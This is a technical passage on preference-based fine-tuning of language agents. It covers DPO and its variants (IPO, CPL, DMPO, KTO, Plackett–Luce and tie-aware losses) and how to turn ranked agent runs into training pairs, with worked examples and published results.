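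Suppose A is the winner and D is the loser, and the reference gives A a log-probability of −40 and D a log-probability of −35, which makes D about 150 times as likely as A. After some training, the policy gives them −38 and −39. The log-ratios are then 2 and −4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 4) = 0.6$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6)$, about 0.44, and the gradient weight is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.6)$, about 0.035.

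| Policy | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of D | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, equal to the reference | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| After some training | −38 | −39 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.035 |
| Same margin, but both runs less likely | −42 | −43 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.035 |
| Much later | −37 | −62 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The third row has the same loss as the second, although A is now less likely than it was at the start. The loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower the winner's probability along with the loser's, which is called likelihood displacement.

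If A and D begin with the same search query, the query's log-ratio cancels out of the margin. Training then acts only where the runs differ, as it does with SWiFt's standardised weights. After the runs diverge, DPO pushes up the probability of every step in A and pushes down that of every step in D, including any sensible ones. Unlike the push from SWiFt's negative weights, DPO's push against D weakens as the margin grows.

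### Order without size

Exponential weighting targets the same optimal policy as DPO but uses the actual rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about 22,000 times the weight of D but only 20 times the weight of B. DPO uses only which trajectory in a pair is preferred, so when A is paired with B or D at the same margin, it pushes down the log-probability of the loser equally hard.

The Bradley–Terry model can still recover the size of the gap if labels are noisy. It predicts that D would win about 269 of 1,000 comparisons with A. Labels favouring A and labels favouring D push the policy in opposite directions, and their effects cancel at a margin of 1.0, the true difference in reward. For A and B, they cancel at 0.3.

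A program that scores runs would never rank D above A, so nothing balances the push towards a larger margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), following an argument by Azar and colleagues, explains that if one output always wins, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability for any finite $\beta$. Human preference data can cause the same problem, because each pair often has only one label and the model has billions of parameters to fit it. The KL penalty from which the derivation started then no longer limits how far the policy moves, so the distance depends largely on how long the developer trains it.

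Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy for DPO's overfitting. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents DPO and IPO as two cases of one objective, which maximises a function of the probability of winning, minus a KL penalty. For DPO that function is the log-odds, which go to infinity as the probability approaches one. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed one, so the penalty still constrains the policy. IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in a synthetic experiment with isolated choices, which is only weak evidence about long agent runs.

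Kevin Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the restriction to preference data the main downside of DPO, since policy-gradient methods can use any reward. The restriction matters little when rewards are binary, because every success beats every failure by the same amount. It can help when a judge ranks runs reliably but gives erratic scores. DPO's derivation also doesn't require the pairs to come from the reference model, whereas the exponential-weight formula is exact only for runs sampled from that model.

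Rafailov and colleagues extend the loss to longer rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. For the sneaker runs, the labeller picks A from all four, then B from the remaining three, then C over D:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}$$

This gives the correct order a probability of about 10%, compared with 4% if all the rewards were equal. The term containing $Z(x)$ cancels in every fraction. With two runs, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

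### Many turns in a predictable environment

The original derivation covers a single response, but an agent's trajectory alternates between text the agent writes and text the environment returns. If the environment is deterministic, the instruction and the agent's actions determine every observation. One can then treat the trajectory as one long response with the observations filled in, and the derivation remains exact.

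*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this argument for software agents, where running the same code in the same state should give the same output. Runs that contradict the environment have zero probability under both the policy and the reference, so excluding them leaves the form of the optimum unchanged. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same property for models that solve maths problems with a code interpreter. Trained over several rounds with new pairs in each, its multi-turn DPO and a related method improved on SFT, and one 7-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 46.1% to 51.2% on the MATH benchmark.

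Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same loss by treating every token as a separate action. The state is all the text so far, and each new token simply extends it. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected reward obtainable from state $s$, after subtracting the KL penalties still to come. For the optimal policy, each token's log-ratio then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

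When we sum this over all the tokens, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the starting state remains. That value is the same for both runs, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ did.

This version gives every token a meaningful score even though the label covers the whole output. Under the optimal policy, a token's log-ratio is positive if the token improves the expected outcome and negative if it worsens it. To check this in practice, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences between summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a management position. The implied rewards changed mainly at the erroneous words.

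A few examples like this show that DPO can find errors inside an output, but not how reliably. The paper also suggests that DPO on full agent runs could learn good exploration, but doesn't test this. Finding an early click that ruined a purchase is probably harder than finding a wrong number in a short summary.

### When the environment is random

In a random environment, the state after an action also depends on chance. Xiong and colleagues repeat the derivation turn by turn for this case. The optimal policy at each turn is

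$$\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Q(h_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking action $a_t$, averaged over the environment's possible replies. Solving for the values and adding up the turns gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} + V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\left[V(h_{t+1})\right] \Big)$$

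The first term is the log-ratio that DPO uses. The second is the same for both runs and cancels. The third measures luck by adding up how much better or worse each reply was than the average reply to that action. It is zero in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it usually differs between the two runs, and DPO wrongly attributes the difference to the agent's actions.

Suppose a customer-service agent asks for an order number, which the customer provides half the time. If the customer provides it, the return goes through and the run scores 1; otherwise the agent declines the return and the run scores 0. Nothing the agent writes after the customer's reply can change the result. The value is therefore 0.5 before the reply and 1 or 0 after it. Luck adds 0.5 to one run and subtracts 0.5 from the other, which accounts for the entire difference in score, so the correct margin is zero.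 DPO would still make the agent less likely to decline, even though declining was right.

More pairs of the same kind would not correct this bias. Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of its variance summed over the turns. The bound therefore grows with the number of unpredictable replies. They propose training a second network to estimate the values and using it to subtract the luck from each comparison, but they leave this for future work and note that it would blur the distinction between DPO and conventional reinforcement learning. The bias is a much bigger problem when training on τ-bench than on WebShop.

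### Contrastive preference learning

The luck term arises because the label depends on the outcome. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a model in which labels depend on the quality of the decisions. Suppose an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and neither of two short segments of its behaviour reaches it. Their summed rewards are equal, but a person would probably prefer the segment that moved towards the goal.

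In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues therefore proposed that people compare trajectories by their regret, which is how far each action falls short of optimal behaviour. They proved that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model identify the set of optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward do not guarantee this.

The negative of an action's regret is its advantage, $Q - V$. When the objective rewards random variety in the policy, with a coefficient $\alpha$, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha$ times the action's log-probability. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula and get

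$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\right)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The method learns a policy directly, without first learning a reward or value function. Hejna and colleagues show that single-response DPO is the special case with segments of length one that start from the same state. If one instead uses log-ratios against a reference model, sets $\gamma = 1$ and compares whole runs, the result is trajectory-level DPO.

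The same training code can therefore rest on two different assumptions about the labels. Under the regret model, the code is also valid in a random environment, because an advantage averages over the possible replies. Both customer-service runs would have zero regret, and a labeller who judged only the agent's decisions would have no reason to prefer either. But an environment's final score includes luck, so the regret model doesn't justify DPO when a program ranks the runs by that score. The model fits better when a person or a capable model reads each run and judges what the agent did.

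The main experiment used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. Hejna and colleagues trained policies to about 50% success, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and cut segments of 64 steps from them. The regret-based labels came from an expert policy with 100% success. Contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when it had one comparison for every two segments and numerical descriptions of the scene as input. The earlier methods included SFT on the preferred segments and P-IQL, which learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning to recorded data. With camera images as input, contrastive preference learning was about as good as P-IQL on most tasks and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL.

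Regret-based labels match the assumption behind contrastive preference learning, although Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should also help P-IQL. Tests with 100 or 500 human preferences gave mixed results. Contrastive preference learning scored 109.1 against 88.6 for P-IQL on one dataset of a simulated hopping robot, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one of a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that one person labelled the walking data by following a fixed rule instead of judging regret.

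With both DPO and Contrastive Preference Learning, many different policies can have the same loss on a finite set of comparisons, and some of them favour actions that appear in none of the data. Contrastive Preference Learning addresses this by multiplying the losing trajectory's term by a number below one, so that the loss is lower when the policy keeps recorded actions likely.

### DMPO and the length of runs

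Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, modify the loss for language agents. They argue that DPO doesn't suit multi-turn tasks because the normalising term at each turn depends on the current state and can't cancel. The token-level derivation shows that these terms do cancel in a deterministic environment, so the objection is only convincing for random environments.

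Their method, DMPO, replaces the KL penalty on the policy with one on its occupancy measure. This is the distribution of situations and actions that the agent encounters, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t\, P^\pi_t(s,a)}{\sum_t \gamma^t}$$

Here $P^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in situation $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$.

The motivation comes from imitation learning, where matching the expert's occupancy encourages a model that has strayed to return to familiar situations. The optimum has the same form as before:

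$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

There is now a single $Z$ for all states. However, each step of a run contributes its own $\beta \log Z$, so a long run collects more of these terms than a short one and they don't cancel. Shi and colleagues solve this with length normalisation, dividing each run's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors. After the environment's probabilities cancel, the loss is

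$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

with the step weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The first action has a weight of 1 and later actions have less.

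Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no policy may be able to reach this optimum. For example, suppose a task gives only a final score, the last action earns 1 point, and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula then multiplies the frequency of the last step, relative to the step before it, by about 22,000. But the agent can reach the last step only through the previous one, so this is impossible unless the reference almost never took that last step. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation and argue that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general when the environment is dynamic.

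The published step weight also conflicts with the paper's explanation of it. The paper's equations imply an additional factor of $\gamma^t$, which would make a small $\gamma$ concentrate training on the first few actions, as Shi and colleagues intend. The published formula omits this factor, so a small $\gamma$ gives all the steps nearly equal weight and the loss is close to ordinary DPO. In a ten-step run, the formula gives the last action a weight of 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Anyone using DMPO should check which version their code implements.

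In the experiments, the winners were expert runs and the losers were runs by the model after SFT. Many losing runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The noisy setting used such runs as the losers, and the clean setting removed them. The table gives rewards in the noisy setting, averaged over three random seeds. "Seen" tasks resemble those in training, and "unseen" tasks differ from them.

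| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO outperforms DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but several of its leads are no larger than the variation between seeds. The largest gap in the table is in DPO's favour, on seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama. DMPO also adds a setting to tune, $\gamma$, for which Shi and colleagues tried ten values.

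In the clean setting, they used Llama to compare DMPO with ETO, the DPO method from Song and colleagues' *Trial and Error*. DMPO scored 0.701 to ETO's 0.698 on WebShop, 0.724 to 0.685 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, and 0.617 to 0.611 on unseen ones. SFT alone scored 0.631, 0.568 and 0.560 on the same three sets of tasks. ETO collects new pairs over several rounds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

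The strongest evidence for DMPO comes from a test of run length. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy losing runs into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on ScienceWorld. DPO's performance fell rapidly as the losing runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable.

Long losing runs are a problem for DPO because it sums log-ratios over all tokens. If every token in a 2,000-token losing run becomes 1% less likely, the run's log-ratio falls by about 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, this alone produces a margin of 2.0 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The same change in a 200-token run produces a margin of only 0.2. The model can therefore reduce the loss on a pair with a long losing run by making every token in that run slightly less likely, without learning which action was wrong. Run D in the sneaker example, which pages through results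 until the steps run out, is a losing run of this kind.

DMPO only partly corrects for length. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the published step weights add up to 3.2 for a five-step run and 9.9 for a fifteen-step run. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains models to use tools in conversation, found that this imbalance biased training towards whichever run in the pair had more turns. It therefore divides each step weight by the sum of the weights in its run. In a deterministic environment, however, the exact derivation uses the plain sum of log-ratios, so full normalisation changes the objective. That change is harder to justify when winners and losers are similar in length.

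Later comparisons can make DMPO look worse than it is. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama's ALFWorld scores on seen and unseen tasks as 60.0 and 67.2 for SFT, 68.6 and 72.4 for ETO, and 43.3 and 55.0 for DMPO. The DMPO scores exactly match those from the noisy setting, where DPO also did worse than this SFT baseline. The table therefore probably compares DMPO trained on noisy pairs with ETO trained on better ones.

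The choice of losing runs also mattered more than the choice of loss in Shi and colleagues' own Llama results. Switching from DPO to DMPO on noisy pairs raised the score by 0.025 on WebShop and 0.018 on seen ScienceWorld tasks. Removing the noisy losing runs raised it by a further 0.035 and 0.105, respectively.

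## Turning a ranking of runs into training pairs

The DPO loss compares one winner with one loser at a time, so a developer with scored runs has to choose which ones to pair. Song and colleagues' ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation) is a good starting point, and most alternatives change one of its steps.

### ETO's loop

1. Train the model on expert runs with SFT. For WebShop, the experts are people and GPT-4, and GPT-4's runs count only if they score above 0.7.
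2. Let the trained agent attempt every training task once, and record the final reward.
3. Pair the agent's run with the expert's run on the same task. The run with the higher reward wins. If the rewards are equal, drop the pair.
4. Freeze a copy of the current model as the reference and train on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model, for one or two rounds in total.

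The run with the higher reward is preferred, even over an expert run. In WebShop, an agent run that scored 1.0 is preferred to an expert run that scored 0.75. In ALFWorld, where the reward is binary, an agent run can at best tie with a successful expert run.

The loop produces few pairs. WebShop has 1,938 training tasks, so a round gives at most 1,938 pairs. ALFWorld has 3,321, but Llama solved 60% of familiar test tasks after SFT. If it failed the other 40% of the training tasks, a round would give about 1,300 pairs. The number is probably lower, because the model has already trained on these tasks.

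In Song and colleagues' published code, each record holds a shared prompt and two continuations, which include the environment's replies and can differ in number of turns. The prompt should match the one the agent will receive in use. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its first version built pairs with a bare system prompt while the working agent received a fuller one, and that the agent's reward fell.

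### Expert winners or the agent's own successes

Expert winners are available even for tasks the agent never solves, and the agent needs to attempt each task only once. However, the two runs in a pair differ in more than whether they succeed. If GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the winner and a small Llama model wrote the loser, DPO can lower its loss by favouring GPT-4's phrasing, which doesn't help complete the purchase.

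Pairing the agent's own successes with its failures removes that difference but requires more sampling. Xiong and colleagues drew 30 runs per maths problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's, and paired one random success with one random failure. Each round started from about 20,000 problems and gave 15,000 to 20,000 training samples, because some problems had no correct run.

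The agent also has to be reasonably competent before DPO. Song and colleagues tried WebShop without any expert runs, and DPO on the agent's own pairs lowered the untuned Llama's average reward from 17.9 to 12.5 out of 100. Filtered imitation instead raised it to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2. A weak agent's winning and losing runs may both be bad, with little difference between them, so it makes sense to imitate the best runs first.

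A training set can also combine runs from different sources. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* pools runs from a teacher model and the student, labels them by whether the final code passes the tests, and pairs runs on the same problem.

### Six pairs from four runs

The four sneaker runs give six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. DPO treats the 0.3 gap between A and B the same as the 1.0 gap between A and D.

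It's possible to work out exactly what training on all six does at the start. The policy still equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same gradient weight, $\beta\,\sigma(0) = \beta/2$. Each pair adds that amount to the push on its winner and subtracts it from the push on its loser. Summed over the six pairs, the update direction is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(C) - 3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(D)\Big)$$

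A run's weight is its wins minus its losses. With $n$ runs and no ties, the run at rank $k$ gets $n + 1 - 2k$. DPO therefore begins as imitation weighted by rank, with negative weights for the lower half. This holds exactly if the first batch contains every pair.

For the sneaker runs, these weights are roughly proportional to SWiFt's standardised rewards, but in other cases the two can be very different. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, gives the example of four outputs scoring 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Standardising gives the second output a weight of −0.43 because its score is close to the worst. DPO gives it a weight of +1 and initially makes it more likely.

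After the first step, each pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, falls as its margin grows. Suppose the policy has learned to avoid D but not yet to distinguish A from B, so that $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 1 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −3 for D.

| Run | Wins − losses | Weight at the first step (× β/2) | Weight later (× β/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 0 | +3 | +1.57 |
| B | 2 − 1 | +1 | −0.43 |
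| C | 1 − 2 | −1 | −0.98 |
| D | 0 − 3 | −3 | −0.17 |

D has the lowest rank, but its weight is now close to zero because the policy already ranks it correctly. B's weight has turned negative because its comparison with A, which the policy still gets wrong, outweighs its wins over C and D. The weights now depend on the policy's remaining errors, unlike in reward-weighted fine-tuning with fixed weights.

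### Best against worst, all pairs or a minimum gap

A common shortcut is to pair only the best and worst runs. This pair has the largest reward gap, but the runs in between, B and C, would get no weight.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on chat models. They sampled 200 replies per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and the five closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a winner two standard deviations above the mean with a loser two below usually gave the best results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on this pairing won 48.18% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after correcting for length, about three percentage points more than when trained on the conventional pairing of best and worst.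 With the same winner and a loser one standard deviation above the mean, its win rate was only 34.63%.

In these experiments, pairing the best reply with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 replies may be too easy to reject. They advise taking the winner from all the samples and the loser from a random five. An agent developer with four or ten runs per task is unlikely to have this problem, and with binary rewards all failures score the same, so there is no "worst" one to avoid.

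Two other results favour large gaps. The image-generation experiments found that large-gap pairs gave a stronger learning signal while small-gap pairs made the model worse, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that favouring large gaps can speed up convergence. However, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours hard pairs, those with a small gap in the model's own implied rewards, and reports better results than selecting by external reward margins. These findings are compatible. The most useful pairs have a large external gap, which means the label is probably right, and a small implied gap, which means the model can still learn from them.

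Small gaps may also be less harmful for agents than for chat models. When a reward model scores two chat replies almost equally, their order is partly noise. WebShop's program computes its scores exactly, so the gap of 0.3 between A and B reflects a real mistake. A minimum gap of 0.5 would remove this pair, along with B–C and C–D. The first-step weights would then be +2, +1, −1 and −2, which still follow the ranking. But in the later situation from the table, B would get a slight push upwards, because no remaining pair ranks A above it. A minimum gap is a sensible precaution with a noisy judge, but it can do harm when the score is exact.

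With binary rewards, the main choice is how many pairs to take from each task. Ten runs with five successes give 25 pairs, while ten runs with one success give nine, all with the same winner. Using every pair favours tasks of middling difficulty and repeats a lone success many times. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents* keeps at most five pairs per task. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics questions, also sets a cap, and alternates the losing runs between wrong answers and missing ones so that one kind of failure doesn't dominate.

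### Ties and one-sided tasks

If every run of a task gets the same reward, the ranking produces no pairs. For an agent that solves the task with probability $p$, this happens in $m$ independent runs with probability $p^m + (1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.9$, all the rewards are the same 66% of the time for four runs and 35% of the time for ten. With $p = 0.01$, they are the same 90% of the time for ten runs, nearly always because every run failed.

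Sampling more runs therefore helps on easy tasks but hardly at all on very hard ones. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of agent runs, tries each task ten times, discards the tasks where all ten runs succeed or all ten fail, and collects 50 runs on each of the others. The same filter would reduce the number of runs needed for DPO, but it would also remove the tasks where all ten runs fail, which are the ones the agent most needs to learn.

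*CoME* (2026), a paper on a mobile-phone agent, keeps such tasks by using a different pairing rule for each case, though it samples reasoning for only one action at a time. If some samples are correct and others are not, good, correct reasoning is the winner and poor, incorrect reasoning is the loser. If all are wrong, the ground-truth reasoning becomes the winner. If all are correct, the sample with the best reasoning wins.

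When every run succeeds, a developer can also break ties by efficiency. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) orders alternative continuations of a run by outcome and efficiency. This can save steps, but the shorter run isn't always better. *Building Coding Agents* compared ways of picking one finished run out of 16. On SWE-bench Lite, choosing the run with the fewest steps solved 49.2% of problems, and choosing the one with the most steps solved 47.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which has cleaner problem descriptions, the paper recommends choosing the run with the most steps because a longer run may include more testing. Always preferring shorter runs in training pairs could therefore teach an agent to skip its tests.

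Near-ties are best left out of ordinary DPO. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence and built one pair from the best and worst, and another from the two with the closest scores. Adding the close pairs produced worse translations than training on the clear pairs alone. It also kept the policy closer to the reference, because the ideal margin for a true tie is zero.

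### Errors in the labels

A wrong label affects DPO in more ways than it affects filtered imitation. Both methods raise the probability of a failed run that is labelled a success. If a successful run is labelled a failure, filtered imitation only loses a training example, but DPO may lower that run's probability.

Both errors are common. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judgements of web-agent runs with those of human experts. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs and such a check never accepts a failure. Out of 100 runs, the check would accept 28 and reject 72, including 22 successes. About 31% of the losers in the DPO data would then be successful runs. Filtered imitation would be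 much safer with this check because it trains only on accepted runs.

If one label in a pair is wrong, the two runs usually have the same true outcome. The order is reversed only if both labels are wrong. If 30% of winners and 30% of losers were mislabelled independently, 49% of pairs would be ordered correctly, 42% would compare two runs with the same true outcome, and 9% would be reversed.

These judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models would probably judge better. People also disagree about whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of phone-agent runs, and any two judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, each student would be wrong about 6% of the time. The students settled disagreements by discussion. A developer could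 reserve that step for runs about to be used as the preferred run in a training pair.

A judge can also compare two runs directly. *FinTrace* (2026), on financial research agents, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each agent run with a reference run, in random order because judges can favour a run for its position. It kept only the pairs that the reference won. This gives cleaner labels, but the winner always comes from the same source, so the model can again learn that source's style. The filter also discards every case in which the agent found a better approach.

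A run can reach the correct final answer despite flawed steps. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes gave a memorised answer after their code had failed, so they removed successful runs in which the model ignored a bug that the interpreter had reported just before the final answer. *TriPhysBench* requires winners to have the right value and a minimum score for solution quality, but notes that this only partly prevents training on flawed derivations.

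### Losses that keep more of the ranking

A developer can also train on the whole ranking, without splitting it into pairs, by using the Plackett–Luce version of DPO. This treats the ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the remaining runs. At the first training step, all the remaining runs are equally likely to be picked at each choice, which gives the weights in the table. The last two rows show other changes to the loss.

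| First-step weight (× β) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all six pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| One winner against unranked losers | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DPO with the reward gap as an offset | 1.97 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −1.97 |

Plackett–Luce pushes D down harder than it pulls A up, because D loses all three choices. This may not help when training agents, because their worst runs are often long loops that already have too much influence on the DPO loss. The formula also ignores the sizes of the reward gaps. All the runs of a task have to contribute to one gradient, which takes more memory if a developer processes them together.

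*STAIF* (2026), on following complex instructions, uses only the first choice, comparing one winner with several unranked losers. That suits a task with one success and several failures. *LiPO* (2024) gives every response in the list a score between 0 and 1, so its framework can use the gaps between scores. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the Plackett–Luce loss more robust to errors in the ranking, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. All four describe lists of single responses to a prompt, so there's little evidence about how well list-wise losses work on long agent runs.

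A simpler way to use the gaps is to subtract an offset $\delta$, which grows with the difference in reward, from the margin $m$. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m - \delta)$. Amini and colleagues call this method ODPO. If $\delta$ equals the reward gap, the A–D pair starts with only 27% more weight than the A–B pair. The difference matters more later in training, because the weight falls to $\beta/2$ at a margin of 1.0 for A–D and 0.3 for A–B. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training still has no natural end point. Amini and colleagues' experiments include summaries, which are much shorter than agent runs.

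Chen and colleagues use a constant offset $\alpha$ and add an explicit probability for ties, following a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

They set $\alpha = \log 3$, so two equally good outputs tie half the time. A pair labelled as a win still increases the margin, while a pair labelled as a tie pulls it towards zero. With this loss, or a similar one based on Davidson's model, adding close pairs no longer hurt performance. The trained models did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

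Labelling two successful agent runs as a tie would discourage the model from abandoning one way of solving the task for the other. It wouldn't help on a task where every run fails, because keeping the failures equally likely doesn't teach the agent how to succeed. Chen and colleagues tested ties only on translation and summarisation.

### KTO and runs without partners

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, from *KTO* (2024), needs only a good or bad label for each run. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $\Delta(y)$ for the log-ratio of a run, the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

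$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the run is good} \\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))\big) & \text{if the run is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_+$ for good runs and $\lambda_-$ for bad ones, and a developer can adjust the two if one kind of run is much more common. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. *KTO* computes it by matching prompts with outputs from other prompts, because the labelled outputs are often unusually good or bad. This requires an extra pass through the model and gives a biased estimate.

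At the first step with $\lambda_+ = \lambda_- = 1$, every good run has a weight of $\beta/4$ and every bad run $-\beta/4$. The weights later shrink in magnitude as $\beta\Delta(y)$ moves away from $\beta z_0$ in either direction. KTO therefore gives little weight to a good run that has become very unlikely, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. KTO's weighting limits the damage from wrong labels but also slows learning from difficult examples.

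KTO can use tasks on which all runs succeed or all fail. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, gives DPO and KTO the same pool of programs, and KTO also trains on those that can't be paired. But KTO doesn't compare runs within a task, so it can't correct for the task's difficulty. If all four runs of a hard task fail after the same sensible search query, KTO lowers the query's probability four times. DPO would have no pairs from that task, and where it does have pairs, a query shared by both runs cancels out.

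Of these alternatives, KTO has had the most testing on agents. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) used it in a language game with hand-labelled good and bad behaviour. Xiong and colleagues compared multi-turn versions of KTO and DPO on four of their maths agents, and DPO was usually ahead, by at most 1.8 percentage points. But they trained KTO on the same sampled successes and failures that they used for DPO pairs, so they didn't test KTO's main advantage, which is that it can use unpaired runs.

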